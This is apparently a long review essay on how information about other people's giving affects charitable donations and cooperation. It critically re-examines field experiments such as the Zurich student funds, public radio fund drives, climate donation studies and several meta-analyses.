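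In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played in groups of three humans and one program, which the researchers labelled as either a human or an AI. Average contributions differed by less than 5 of 100 tokens between the two labels, and excluding the 18.6% of participants who doubted the description of their group did not significantly change the result. Under either label, every contribution also benefited two other people, so the experiment can't show whether people would cooperate with only machines.

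The remaining explanation is habit. In everyday life, people who do their part when others do theirs often gain from it, because they will meet again or because others are watching. They may learn to cooperate this way without calculating and carry the habit into a game with computers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues cite a study in which people who said they had treated computers like human partners cooperated with them more. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on social norms.

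Habit is a weaker explanation for why people changed their behaviour. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's subjects gave computers 41% of their tokens before the game with people and between 27% and 35% after it. Contributions fell most among those who had seen their own earnings in between. People learning how to earn more would do this, but there is no obvious reason why seeing their earnings would affect people who match others automatically. A habit could still weaken when people see that it lowers their earnings, so the result favours confusion but doesn't rule out habit.

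Burton-Chellew and colleagues argue that even if habit explained why people cooperate with computers, it would not support the usual interpretation of these games. People who cooperate automatically with computers may do the same with anonymous strangers, and their contributions would then not show how much they care about the strangers' earnings. This is a fair objection to using contribution tables to measure concern for others, but a weaker one to conditional cooperation itself, which describes what people do without specifying why.

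The difference between habit and confusion matters more outside the laboratory. A person who gives out of habit when others give should also do so when a charity tells her about other donors, but a person who gave because she misread the payoffs of an abstract game should not make a similar mistake with a charity, because she knows that a donation leaves her with less money. Cotten and colleagues expect people to recognise this conflict between private and common interests in real life. They cite as a warning an experiment by Laury and Taylor, in which students who appeared more altruistic in a laboratory game were no more likely to contribute to planting trees in their city.

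## Charity experiments that tell people how many others gave

Confusion about payoffs is much less of a problem when researchers test conditional cooperation with donations to real charities. Several researchers have given potential donors social information (what other donors did) and then counted how many gave.

### The Zurich student funds

Every semester, the University of Zurich asks its students whether they want to add a donation to the tuition fee. A student can give 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to a fund that offers cheap loans to students in financial difficulty, 5 francs (about $3) to a fund that supports foreign students, or 12 francs to both. She can't give any other amount, and other students don't learn what she chose.

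Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, used these decisions for what they believed was the first field experiment on conditional cooperation. They picked 2,500 continuing students at random. The university told 1,000 of them that 64% of students had contributed to the two funds in the past, and another 1,000 that 46% had. The remaining 500 guessed the share and could earn money for a good guess. All other continuing students served as a control group and received no figure.

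Both figures were true. The 64% came from a recent semester, and the 46% was an average over the last ten years. A new form probably explains much of the gap, since the ten-year average included semesters when students used a less convenient one. Before 1998, students received two invoices, one for the tuition fee alone and one that included both donations, and paid whichever they preferred. After the change, they ticked boxes and received a single invoice a month later. Frey and Meier (2002), in *Pro-social Behavior, Reciprocity or Both?*, report that the share of students giving to both funds then rose from an average of 44% to 62%. They suggest that promising money for next month hurts less than paying it now.

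The table shows how many students gave to at least one fund.

| What students read | Share who gave |
|---|---|
| 64% had contributed | 77.0% |
| 46% had contributed | 74.7% |
| No figure | 72.9% |

The difference of 2.3 percentage points between the two messages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Some students didn't re-enrol, which left roughly 880 in each group. With groups that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 2.3 points, each group would need about 5,400 students.

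Students who read the higher figure also gave more often than the control group, by 4.1 percentage points. That gap is harder to attribute to chance because the control group was large. But students who read the lower figure also gave more often than the control group, by 1.8 points, even though that figure, 46%, is well below the 57% that students expected on average. If only the information about others mattered, this message should have reduced giving. The increase may be due to chance, or any message about the funds may remind students to give. Comparing the two message groups with each other controls for any reminder effect, since both received a message.

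### Taking past giving into account

More than half of the students had given in every earlier semester, and about 10% never had. Most of these students would probably make the same choice again whatever they read, and the differences between them make a small effect harder to detect. Frey and Meier dealt with this in two ways.

One analysis compares each student's choices across semesters. It excludes students who always made the same choice, because they show no change to explain. Among the rest, the odds of giving were about 1.5 times as high after the 64% message as after the 46% message (p = 0.02). A student with an even chance of giving after reading the lower figure would have about a 60% chance after reading the higher one.

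The other analysis includes all the students who received a message and controls for the share of earlier semesters in which each had given. The estimated difference is 4.6 points. Frey and Meier report a p-value below 0.01 for this estimate, but their test statistic of 2.20 corresponds to about 0.03.

This estimate is twice the raw difference, partly because it applies to a student with an average record of giving. The published coefficients imply different effects for students with other records.

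| Earlier semesters in which she gave | Chance of giving after reading 46% | Chance of giving after reading 64% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 16% |
| Half | 58% | 65% |
| All | 94% | 96% |

More than half of the students belong in the last row, so the average effect across all students is probably between 3 and 4 points. The rest of the gap between that average and 2.3 points presumably arose because the group that read the lower figure happened to contain more regular givers.

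The adjustments are legitimate because the university chose the students at random and a message can't change what students did in earlier semesters. But the case for a difference between the two messages depends on them. The unadjusted results are consistent with the higher figure having lowered giving by 1 or 2 points or raised it by about 6. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the effect is positive, but much weaker evidence of its size.

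Frey and Meier also compared students by their past giving. Those who had always given and those who had never given hardly reacted to the messages, while those who had given in some semesters reacted most. This comparison is needed because the formula behind the table would produce the largest effect for people with about a 50 percent chance of giving, even if they were no more responsive than others.

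The students who always gave are not necessarily the unconditional contributors seen in laboratory experiments. Because the choice was yes or no, a student who was already going to give couldn't show that the message had made her more willing. She may also be a conditional cooperator who has always believed, correctly, that most students give.

Donations to the same funds provide some evidence that generosity in the laboratory carries over to real giving. Gächter cites an experiment by Benz and Meier in which 99 students could donate to the funds during a laboratory session. The correlation between their donations in the session and their average donation over the previous four semesters was a modest 0.28. This result concerns how much people give rather than how they respond to others.

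### What beliefs alone would have suggested

The researchers asked 500 students to guess what percentage of their fellow students would contribute to both funds, and 258 took part. They expected 57% to contribute, but 67% did. Those who expected more of their fellow students to contribute were also more likely to give, with a correlation of 0.34. The table compares the effect of reading that 64% contributed, instead of 46%, with the effect of believing it.

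| Comparison | Difference in the chance of giving |
|---|---|
| Students who believed 64% and students who believed 46% | 11.5 points |
| The same, controlling for past giving | 5.3 points |
| Students who read 64% and students who read 46%, controlling for past giving | 4.6 points |
| The same, without the control | 2.3 points |

An estimate of the effect based on beliefs alone would therefore have been more than twice as large as the best estimate from the experiment. Frey and Meier attribute the excess to false consensus, part of which disappears when they control for past giving. Their earlier survey of 3,256 students makes this explanation plausible. About 79% said their friends didn't know whether they had contributed, and 76% said they never talked to friends about the funds. With so little information, students might well guess what others gave from their own choices.

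Studies that rely on beliefs alone can therefore be badly misleading, and most have no record of past behaviour to correct for this. Without that record, a researcher using the Zurich data would have found a strong relationship (p < 0.001) but could not have known that half of it came from differences in how generous students already were.

However, false consensus may explain less of the excess than the table suggests, because students may not have fully believed the figure they read. A student who expected 57% and reads 46% may end up believing something in between. If the two messages moved students' beliefs only 9 points apart instead of 18, a 4.6-point difference in giving would be about 0.5 points for each point of belief, close to the 0.6 points found among students who simply stated their beliefs. Frey and Meier asked only the third group for its beliefs, so we can't tell how much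 the messages changed what students believed.

### Stating the share of givers or of non-givers

Anchoring is another possible explanation, since people in Prague gave more after seeing meaningless high numbers. Meier (2005), in *Does Framing Matter for Conditional Cooperation?*, used the same Zurich funds to study the effect of wording, but his experiment is also relevant to anchoring. He told some students what percentage of students had contributed and others the equivalent percentage who had not. In both versions, the figure described either a relatively high or a relatively low level of giving.

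Saying that 64% of students give is the same as saying that 36% don't. Meier found that students were more likely to give when more others had given, whichever wording they read. Those who read about non-givers were therefore more likely to give when the number they saw was lower, so students seem to have responded to what the information meant rather than to the size of the number.

The response was weaker when the wording stressed non-givers. Anchoring could explain this, but so could the attention drawn to people who don't pay, which might give a hesitant student an excuse. Either explanation supports telling potential donors how many people give. Meier also found that men and women responded differently to the comparison with others.

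None of this shows why students follow one another. Frey and Meier mention that students may want to follow a social norm, care about fairness, such as reciprocity, or take other people's donations as a sign that the fund is worthwhile. Reciprocity seems the least likely reason, because the money goes to students who need loans or come from abroad, so most donors have received nothing from other donors to repay.

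### Ski tracks, bike trails and a donation box

Skiers and cyclists benefit from others' donations, which pay for the tracks they use. Heldt (2005), in *Conditional cooperation in the field*, asked cross-country skiers in Sweden for cash towards preparing the tracks. According to Gächter, some of them learned that 70% of other tourists had donated. A significantly larger share of these skiers gave than of those who received no information. This supports the Zurich result, but because the comparison group wasn't given a lower figure, part of the difference could come from hearing anything at all about donations.

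In Heldt's *Informal sanctions and conditional cooperation*, 79% of skiers paid at a resort with an informal system of sanctions, compared with 36% at a resort without one. Social pressure may matter much more than information in places like these, but the two resorts could differ in many other ways, so the sanctions may not account for the whole gap.

Nowak and Heldt (2023), in *Financing recreational trails through donations*, tried a similar message on mountain bikers in Rörbäcksnäs, a Swedish village where volunteers maintain the trails. The original sign asked for 20 kronor a ride or 100 a season. Midway through the summer of 2020, the researchers replaced it with one stating that 70% of recent visitors had donated. They surveyed 120 bikers before the change and 84 after it.

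| | Original sign | New sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share who said they donated | 55.8% | 72.6% |
| Average guess of how many others donate | 41% | 52% |

The rise of almost 17 points is several times the effect in Zurich, but the design makes it hard to interpret. The two groups visited at different times and were not randomly assigned to a sign. The new sign also mentioned an average donation of 110 kronor, described the volunteers' work, and appealed to bikers to act together, so any of these changes could have raised donations. The data came from a survey, which donors may be more likely to answer. In the Zurich survey, 73% of students said they had contributed, but university records showed a true share of 68%.

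The 70% figure came from the first six days of interviews, when 71.4% of 51 bikers said they had donated. Over the whole period with the original sign, the share was 55.8%, so the 70% figure probably overstated how many people gave, though the researchers couldn't have known this when they put it on the sign.

After the change, the bikers' most common guess was 70%, so some of them had clearly read the sign and accepted its figure. But the average guess rose by only 11 points, when it would have risen by 29 if everyone had accepted the figure. If the Zurich students adjusted their beliefs as little, the experiment there understates how strongly giving depends on beliefs.

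A clear donation box can also show people what others have given. Martin and Randal (2008), in *How is donation behaviour affected by the donations of others?*, varied the contents of one in the foyer of the City Gallery in Wellington, which charged no admission. The box held a few large notes, several small notes, a large amount of coins, or nothing. Visitors donated significantly more when it contained money than when it was empty. The NZ Herald reported that coins attracted small gifts, while notes attracted larger gifts from fewer people.

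The contents of a box show both how many people have given and how much. A pile of coins suggests many small donors, and a few large notes suggest a few generous ones. The visitors' behaviour fits the idea that people judge what a normal gift is by what others give. Some who saw notes may have decided that a normal gift was more than they wanted to pay. Visitors may take an empty box to mean that nobody gives or that the gallery no longer uses it.

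The Christian Science Monitor added that visitors also tended to pass by a full box. If so, visitors weren't only matching others, and some may have thought the gallery already had enough money. This would be crowding out, but a sentence in a newspaper is weak evidence for it. Many other things also affect giving. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that the day of the week mattered most, with donations per visitor 51% higher on Sundays than on other days (Martin and Randal, 2009, *How Sunday, price, and social norms influence donation behaviour*).

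### Correcting beliefs about climate action

If people give more when they think others give, and they underestimate how many do, a charity could raise donations just by telling people the true number. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) tested this in the United States in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*. They first surveyed 2,000 adults. Of these, 62% said they tried to fight global warming, and 67% underestimated that share. A larger share, 79%, said that people should try to fight it, but 76% underestimated that share, and the average guess was 61%.

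In the experiment, another 6,000 people each divided $450 between themselves and atmosfair, a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The researchers carried out some of these decisions, chosen at random. Before deciding, some people learned one of the two true figures. Learning that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming raised donations by $12, or 4.7%. Learning that 79% think people should do so raised them by $16, or 6.3%.

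The first figure is a descriptive norm (what people do) and the second an injunctive norm (what people approve of). Information about approval worked at least as well as information about behaviour, unlike in Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game. But the two messages didn't conflict here, and someone who learns that 79% of people approve of climate action may conclude that many of them also act.

Most of the increase came from people who had underestimated the true figures. Those who had overestimated them gave slightly more after learning the truth, though not significantly so, whereas conditional cooperators should have given less. This could be due to a reminder effect, like the one that may have occurred in Zurich, or to a wish to please the researchers, although Andre and colleagues disguised the purpose of the information to prevent that.

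The messages had the largest effect on people who doubted that humans are changing the climate. Without a message, these sceptics gave $142 less than people who accepted this, and the message about behaviour closed 27% of that gap, or about $38. This may be because sceptics who learn how many others are trying to stop global warming start to wonder whether the problem is real. They would then be learning from others rather than doing their share because others do theirs. Andre and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that sceptics tend to hold communal values, which might make them more responsive to what their fellow citizens do.

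Other tests have been less encouraging. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) found that people in 11 countries underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by between 7.5 percentage points (Indonesia) and 20.8 (Brazil). Telling them the true share had little effect, except perhaps on their willingness to express their own view. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026) told people how many others supported a carbon tax. Those who had underestimated this support donated no more than before, and those who had overestimated it donated less. The information did make people more willing to attend discussions of climate policy with their peers.

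The kind of fact that people learn may explain part of the disagreement. Supporting a tax costs nothing, so a conditional cooperator who learns that support is high still knows little about how many others would give their own money. But this can't explain why donations fell among those who had overestimated support.

*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* is more relevant here because it also measured people's beliefs about how many others donate. Across five preregistered experiments with 5,081 participants, people again underestimated how many others support climate action, but they overestimated how many donate to it or engage politically. Correcting their beliefs had some effect on their stated willingness to donate but no effect on what they actually gave.

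The study attributes both errors to the way people estimate proportions in general. If people who are unsure of a percentage answer halfway between the truth and 50%, they will estimate 65% for a view that 80% of the population holds, and 30% for a donation that 10% make. They would make these errors even if they weren't especially pessimistic about other people. The Zurich students' guess of 57%, when the true share was 67%, also fits this pattern.

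### How large the effect is and when it disappears

Where randomised experiments found an effect on giving, it was small. In Zurich, reading the higher figure led 2 to 5 more students in every hundred to donate, and the American messages raised donations by about 5%. If the effect were 4.6 percentage points, a message to 1,000 students would bring in 46 extra donors and at most 552 francs a semester. That is worthwhile for a sentence on a form, but the switch from two invoices to tick boxes went with an increase of 18 points, about four times as much.

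A charity that tests such a message on a few hundred people will probably miss an effect this small. If it does find a significant effect, chance is likely to have exaggerated the size. This is another reason to doubt that a sign on a bike trail will usually raise the share of donors by 17 points.

The effect also disappears for some people and some messages. Students who always or never gave hardly reacted in Zurich, so a message sent only to a charity's most loyal donors may achieve little, at least where the size of the gift is fixed. The true share of donors also has to be higher than people expect, which is a problem for the many causes to which only a minority gives. If 10% of people donate and most guess 30%, people who see the true figure learn that fewer others give than they thought. The evidence is divided on whether donations then fall. They fell in the carbon tax experiment,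 but not among the Americans who had overestimated climate action. Conditional cooperation is therefore no reason to expect that publishing the figure will help such a charity.

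## Charity experiments that tell people how much others gave

A charity that only a minority of people support can still tell potential donors about one generous gift. The size of that gift gives people an idea of how much to donate, whereas the share of people who donate is a cue about whether to donate at all. Hearing about a generous gift can lead donors to give more but discourage others from donating.

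### Callers to a public radio station

Shang and Croson (2009), in *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution*, studied two fund drives at a public radio station on the East Coast of the United States. Experimenters answered the phones as volunteers and asked whether each caller was a new or renewing member. They then told most callers that another member had contributed $75, $180 or $300, and asked how much the caller would like to pledge. A control group heard no figure.

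All three figures came from real gifts. The median gift in the previous year's drives was $75, while $180 and $300 were at the 85th and 90th percentiles. A paper note covered the sentence on each form until the experimenter had to read it out, so the sentence couldn't affect how friendly the experimenter was at the start of the call.

Callers who heard that someone else had given $300 gave $119.70 on average, 12% more than the control group's $106.72. The table shows how often callers chose two popular amounts and how many of the new members gave again a year later.

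| What callers heard | Callers | Gave $75 | Gave $120 | New members who gave again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 122 | 12% | 32% | 12% |
| $75 | 96 | 24% | 30% | 23% |
| $180 | 216 | 13% | 38% | 25% |
| $300 | 137 | 5% | 41% | 32% |

Only one of the 137 callers who were told that another donor had given $300 pledged exactly that much. Hearing about the $300 gift, which was $193 above the control group's average, raised gifts by $13, or about 7 cents for each dollar of difference. That is far less than the 50 cents or so per dollar in many contribution tables, but the callers heard about one person's gift rather than a group's average.

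The size of the effect is uncertain. A regression that controls for factors such as the day and the caller's sex puts it at about $40, three times the simple difference between the averages. The estimate falls to $20 without the eight largest gifts, and to $11 with a method that gives extreme gifts less weight. All of these estimates are statistically significant, so the experiment is good evidence that hearing about a $300 gift raised donations.

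In *Social Influences in Giving*, published in Nonprofit Quarterly, the researchers advise fundraisers to mention a gift between the 90th and 95th percentiles. The upper limit comes from another experiment, in which gifts fell when the amount mentioned rose from $600 (the 95th percentile) to $1,000 (the 99th). Croson and Shang (2008) summarise that experiment in *The impact of downward social information on contribution decisions*.

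There is less evidence for the lower limit. In the analysis that gives extreme gifts less weight, hearing about a $180 gift raised pledges by $8.50, and hearing about a $300 gift raised them only slightly more, by $10.70. Among new members, the $180 figure worked slightly better. The results support mentioning a fairly high figure that donors will still find reasonable, but they don't show that the 90th percentile works better than the 85th.

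### New and renewing members

Shang and Croson report that the $300 figure influenced new members but not renewing ones. They expected this because people who have given before should be more certain about how much to give. But the evidence for this difference is weaker than their report suggests. With all gifts included, the estimated increase was about $34 for new members and $43 for renewing members, but the estimate for renewing members was so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance. When six very large gifts were excluded, the estimate for renewing members was close to zero. Renewing members may well respond less, but the experiment had too few of them to show it.

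*The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Murphy, Batmunkh and colleagues, 2015) reports a replication with Alaska Public Media that found no evidence that information about others affected donations. Most of the donors were renewing members, so the result could be consistent with the original experiment. If that explains the result, the method will do little for a station that relies on existing members. But the original contrast between new and renewing members is too uncertain to justify dismissing the failed replication, which should also lower our confidence in the effect itself. A test with several hundred first-time donors would be more informative.

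People who hear this kind of message may feel they gave too much and stay away the next year. But the new members who had heard $300 were more likely to give again than those who had heard no figure, and the station received $29.95 per person from them a year later, compared with $10.62 from the control group. The larger first gifts seem unlikely to have caused this. The $75 figure hadn't raised first gifts, yet new members who had heard it also came back more often than the control group, though not significantly so. Croson and Shang's 2008 paper, however, describes contributions a year later as the same in all groups. The results are reassuring about the risk of driving donors away, but I wouldn't count on a lasting gain.

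### A figure below last year's gift

A gift amount that is generous for one donor can be low for another. In their 2008 experiment, Croson and Shang studied 225 station members who renewed by phone or mail after learning about another member's gift. They compared each member's new gift with that member's gift from the year before.

| Other member's gift | Donors | Average change from last year |
|---|---|---|
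| Higher than the donor's last gift | 161 | +$12.08 |
| Equal to it | 22 | +$5.46 |
| Lower than it | 42 | −$24.05 |

Low figures seem to have lowered gifts by about $24, twice as much as high figures raised them. Croson and Shang explain that donors want to conform to the figure they are given, but self-interest always inclines them to give less. Self-interest therefore offsets part of the effect of conformity when the figure is high and adds to it when the figure is low. If the two effects simply add up, conformity changes a gift by about $18 and self-interest by about $6, which produces a rise of $12 (18 − 6) or a fall of $24 (18 + 6).

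However, people's gifts vary from year to year, and this alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a donor who usually gives $100 gave $240 last year. If she now hears a figure of $180, it counts as low because it is below her last gift. If she then returns to her usual $100, her gift falls by $140, but it would have fallen by that amount whatever figure she heard. Similarly, someone who gave unusually little last year is likely to hear a figure above their last gift and to give more this year.

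The researchers chose the figures at random, but whether a figure was high or low for a donor also depended on her last gift, which was not random. Comparing donors who had given the same amount but heard different figures would avoid this problem, as would including a group that heard no figure. The same problem could explain why renewing members responded here but did not clearly respond in the 2009 analysis.

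The two-to-one ratio is also imprecise, and other experiments haven't found it. *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms* reports a task in which others' generosity raised giving about as much as others' selfishness lowered it. People gave €25.66 on average without information, €29.36 when others were generous and €22.54 when others were selfish.

### The level and spread of several gifts

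Donors often see more than one earlier gift, for example on a fundraising website. *Social Influence in Donation Behavior*, a 2026 preprint in the journal eLife, reports four experiments with 1,491 people in total. Participants first decided how much to give to each of 20 charities. For each charity, they then saw five other people's gifts, one after another, and decided again.

People who saw generous gifts raised their own, and people who saw small gifts lowered theirs. In the one experiment with real money, the increase was about 7 points and the decrease about 8, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect carried over to five new charities for which participants saw no one else's gifts. People who had earlier seen generous gifts gave these charities about 17 points more than people who had seen small ones. The stakes were low, since 100 points were worth a dollar.

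The researchers also varied how much the observed gifts differed from one another. This had almost no effect on the average amount people gave, but their own gifts became more alike after they had seen similar gifts. In the Groningen experiment, by contrast, people gave slightly less to uneven groups, but a low contributor there was taking advantage of the person deciding, whereas someone who gives little to a charity isn't taking anything from other donors.

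One of eLife's reviewers objected that no group made the second round of decisions without seeing other people's gifts. Some of the changes might have happened anyway, because participants remembered their first answers, grew tired or sensed that the researchers wanted them to change their minds. This is a serious problem for the claim that seeing others' gifts makes people's own gifts more alike. It matters much less for the comparison between people who saw generous gifts and people who saw small ones, because both groups decided twice and the researchers assigned people to them at random.

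The preprint also reports that people with more psychopathic traits followed others more. Reviewers doubted this too, because these people gave less at first in three of the experiments and so had more room to increase their giving when shown a generous example. The researchers have agreed to reanalyse the result.

### Larger gifts from fewer people

The radio callers had already decided to donate when they heard how much another donor had given. A letter reaches people who haven't decided, and a high figure may discourage some of them. *The Effect of Social Information on Giving from Lapsed Donors* reports an experiment in which a large charity wrote to people who had stopped giving. Compared with letters that mentioned a low gift, letters that mentioned a relatively high one raised the average donation by $14.95, or 45%, but reduced the probability of giving by 4.1%.

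Whether the charity gained depends on whether the 4.1% fall in donors is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, from 100 donors to about 96, the high figure raised total donations by almost 40%. If it is in percentage points, the high figure reduced total donations unless more than about 13% of people would have responded to the low one. That would be a high response rate for lapsed donors, since fewer than 5% of the radio station's members answered its renewal letter. The two groups of lapsed donors also differed before they received the letters. The analysis corrects for this by matching similar people, which is less reliable than comparing groups that were alike from the start.

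*Anonymity, reciprocity, and conformity* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2008) reports a similar trade-off at a national park in Costa Rica. When visitors heard that others typically gave $2, more of them donated than when they heard no figure, but they gave smaller amounts. When the figure was $10, those who donated gave more. The overall effect on the park's income was small. Donating in front of the person who asked, instead of in private, raised contributions by 25%.

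*Thinking of norms—or being told what they are* (Sabato, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a high figure discourages people. 376 Israeli students decided how much of a 100-shekel raffle prize they would give to a charity for ill and disabled people if they won. Some read either that most students had given about 20 shekels or that most had given about 70. Others read that the recommended amount was either 20 or 70. A control group read an unrelated fact, about how many pens a student's ink would fill, that contained one of the same numbers. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

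| What students read | Share who gave | Average gift among givers | Average per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most gave about 20 | 83% | 39 | 32 |
| Most gave about 70 | 56% | 59 | 33 |
| About 20 is recommended | 82% | 37 | 31 |
| About 70 is recommended | 62% | 59 | 37 |
| Unrelated fact | 75% | 48 | 36 |

The average gift among givers was about half again as large with the high figures as with the low ones, but the charity would have received about as much per student as with the high figures if it had mentioned no gift. The unrelated numbers made no difference, which is evidence against anchoring as the explanation here, although anchoring mattered in the Prague experiment.

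The students who still gave may not have become more generous either. If a high figure mainly discourages people who would have given a little, the average gift among the remaining donors rises even if none of them gives more. The share of students who gave was about 19 percentage points lower among those told that most had given 70 than in the control group. If the students who were put off would otherwise have given about 14 shekels each, their absence alone would explain the rise in the average gift from 48 to 59. Researchers who report only the average gift among donors can therefore make a message look successful when it raises no extra money.

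### A large early gift as a sign of quality

Donors to a charity rarely know how well it will use their money, whereas players in a laboratory game know from the instructions exactly what a contribution is worth. Someone who gives a large sum early may have researched the charity. Vesterlund (2003) built a theory on this idea in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*. As Shang and Croson summarise it, larger gifts from others raise a donor's opinion of the charity's quality, so she wants to give more.

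A small example shows why even selfish people might follow a large gift. Two people each have one token to keep or contribute. A contributed token pays each of them 0, 0.75 or 1.5 tokens, and all three values are equally likely. Only the person who moves first knows the true value.

With no other information, the second person would expect a contributed token to return 0.75, so she would keep it. If she sees the first person contribute, she can infer that the value is not 0, because he would then have kept his token. The value must be 0.75 or 1.5, an average of 1.125. That is more than the 1 token she would have by not contributing, so she contributes too. The first person can predict this. If the value is 0.75, he ends up with 1.5 tokens when they both contribute and only 1 when he keeps his token. He therefore contributes, even though his own token returns only 0.75 to him.

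Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) tested a game of this kind in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*. People contributed more when an informed player moved first than when both chose at the same time. When both players knew the value, moving in sequence made little difference. This is good evidence for signalling, because a follower who only wanted to return a kind act would have had the same reason to do so whether or not they knew the value.

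Fundraisers often announce that they already have part of the money they need. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested the effect of such announcements in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, using letters that asked for donations to buy computers for a university. Letters saying that the university already had 67% of the money raised almost six times as much as letters saying it had 10%. According to Croson and Shang, both the share of people who gave and the average gift increased. If money already raised had crowded out new gifts, donations would have fallen.

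Seed money may signal that a project is good, but it also brings the project closer to its goal, so donors have less reason to fear that it will fail. The researchers removed that fear for some people by promising a refund if the campaign missed its target. The promise raised the average gift but not the number of donors, so fear of failure probably isn't the main reason that seed money brought in more donors. However, the experiment doesn't show that the main reason is the signal of quality.

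Signalling is a less convincing explanation for the radio results, because the callers listened to the station and could judge its quality themselves. Signalling also can't easily explain why telling callers about a $1,000 gift would raise less money than telling them about a $600 one, since a larger gift ought to be at least as good a sign of quality. But a donor who wants to give what is normal for people like her might well ignore a gift of $1,000.

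### What others give and what one ought to give

A stated amount can be what others gave (a descriptive norm) or what others say people should give (an injunctive norm). Van Teunenbroek, Bekkers and Beersma (2020) compared the two in *Others are doing it too* by asking 1,029 British people how much of a £10 gift card they would donate if they won it. Some read that other participants gave £5, some read that others said people like them should give £5, and some read both statements.

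The researchers left out the 176 people who gave the full £10, because the information didn't seem to affect them. The table compares the researchers' averages with the averages for all participants, which can be calculated from the published figures.

| What people read | Average gift among donors, without £10 gifts | Average per person, everyone included |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | £4.10 | £3.61 |
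| Others gave £5 | £4.45 | £3.49 |
| Others said people should give £5 | £4.53 | £3.82 |
| Both statements | £4.35 | £3.94 |

In the middle column, only the statement about what people should give had a significant effect, raising gifts by 10%. But the 8p difference between the two single statements is far too small to show that telling people what they should give works better than telling them what others gave. With everyone included, people who read that others gave £5 donated slightly less than those who read nothing. Leaving out the £10 gifts is risky because someone who would have given £10 may give £5 instead after learning that others did.

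The information also didn't change what participants believed others had given or should give, so it is unclear how it could have worked through norms. But Shang and Croson cite their own research, in which such information changed both beliefs, and people whose beliefs changed more also gave more.

Other comparisons of the two kinds of norm disagree. In *Dictator Game Giving*, Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) told people in an online dictator game that a certain amount was either normal or suggested. A suggested amount made people more likely to give at least that much, while a normal amount had no clear effect. Bicchieri and Xiao found the reverse when the two norms conflicted. In Sabato's raffle, it made almost no difference whether 70 shekels was the usual or the recommended gift.

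The difference was larger when Sabato gave no figures and asked another 392 students to think about a norm. Those who first said how much one ought to give donated 45.7 shekels on average, compared with 37.0 in a group that answered no such question. Those who first predicted what most students would give donated 31.6, which isn't significantly below 37.0. A student who has just said how much one ought to give may feel like a hypocrite if she gives less, so the question may raise donations as much through a desire to be consistent as through norms.

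The predictions themselves are harder to reconcile with conditional cooperation. When students predicted what most others would give, the average answer was about 10 shekels, and 78% predicted nothing. Yet students gave three times as much as they predicted. Many people evidently donate without believing that others will, at least when the money is a prize they will probably never win.

### Combining the studies

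*Look to Others Before You Leap*, a 2020 review by van Teunenbroek, Bekkers and Beersma, covers 35 studies of information about others' gifts. They describe the results as mostly positive, with increases of between 10% and 66% where there was an effect, though several studies found no effect or a negative one. Counting studies in this way has limits, because the same study can be classified differently. They list the 2009 radio experiment among those without an effect and later cite it as an example of a small positive effect. Both descriptions are defensible, since the result depends on which members and which figure one looks at.

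A meta-analysis avoids such choices by averaging effect sizes. Chapman, Spence and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norms and Charitable Giving*, combined 113 samples with 100,469 people in 22 countries and found an average correlation of 0.18 between norms and giving. If half of all people faced a norm in favour of giving and half of all people gave, this correlation would mean that 59% of those who faced the norm gave, compared with 41% of the rest. The simple difference between the two messages in Zurich corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03.

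The average of 0.18 is high partly because it covers more than messages from charities. Chapman and colleagues found a stronger relationship for norms that people had internalised than for norms presented to them. A correlation between people's own beliefs and their giving can arise from false consensus, the tendency to assume that others behave as we do. The average is probably too optimistic for a fundraiser, who can only present a norm.

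The relationship was also stronger for norms about what people ought to do than for norms about what they actually do, and for norms among friends and family than for norms not tied to a group. It was stronger among younger people and in collectivist societies, and possibly when others could see the gift. Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one feature at a time.

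Publication bias is a more serious concern. Chapman and colleagues found effects only in published research and in studies without a plan registered in advance. Researchers who find nothing often don't publish, and those without a registered plan can try several analyses and report the one that worked. For comparison, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* combined 21 reviews of fundraising methods and estimated an average correlation of 0.08. It would be surprising if mentioning other people's behaviour really worked more than twice as well as the typical method.

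Some registered studies found no effect, but others found that people do respond to others' gifts. In all four preregistered experiments in the eLife preprint, participants gave more after seeing generous examples than after seeing stingy ones. But they saw a hundred gifts in a row, and the experiments compared two opposite messages. Van Teunenbroek and colleagues, who also registered their plan, tested something closer to what a charity can do by comparing a one-sentence message with no message. They found a modest increase that depended on which donors they counted.
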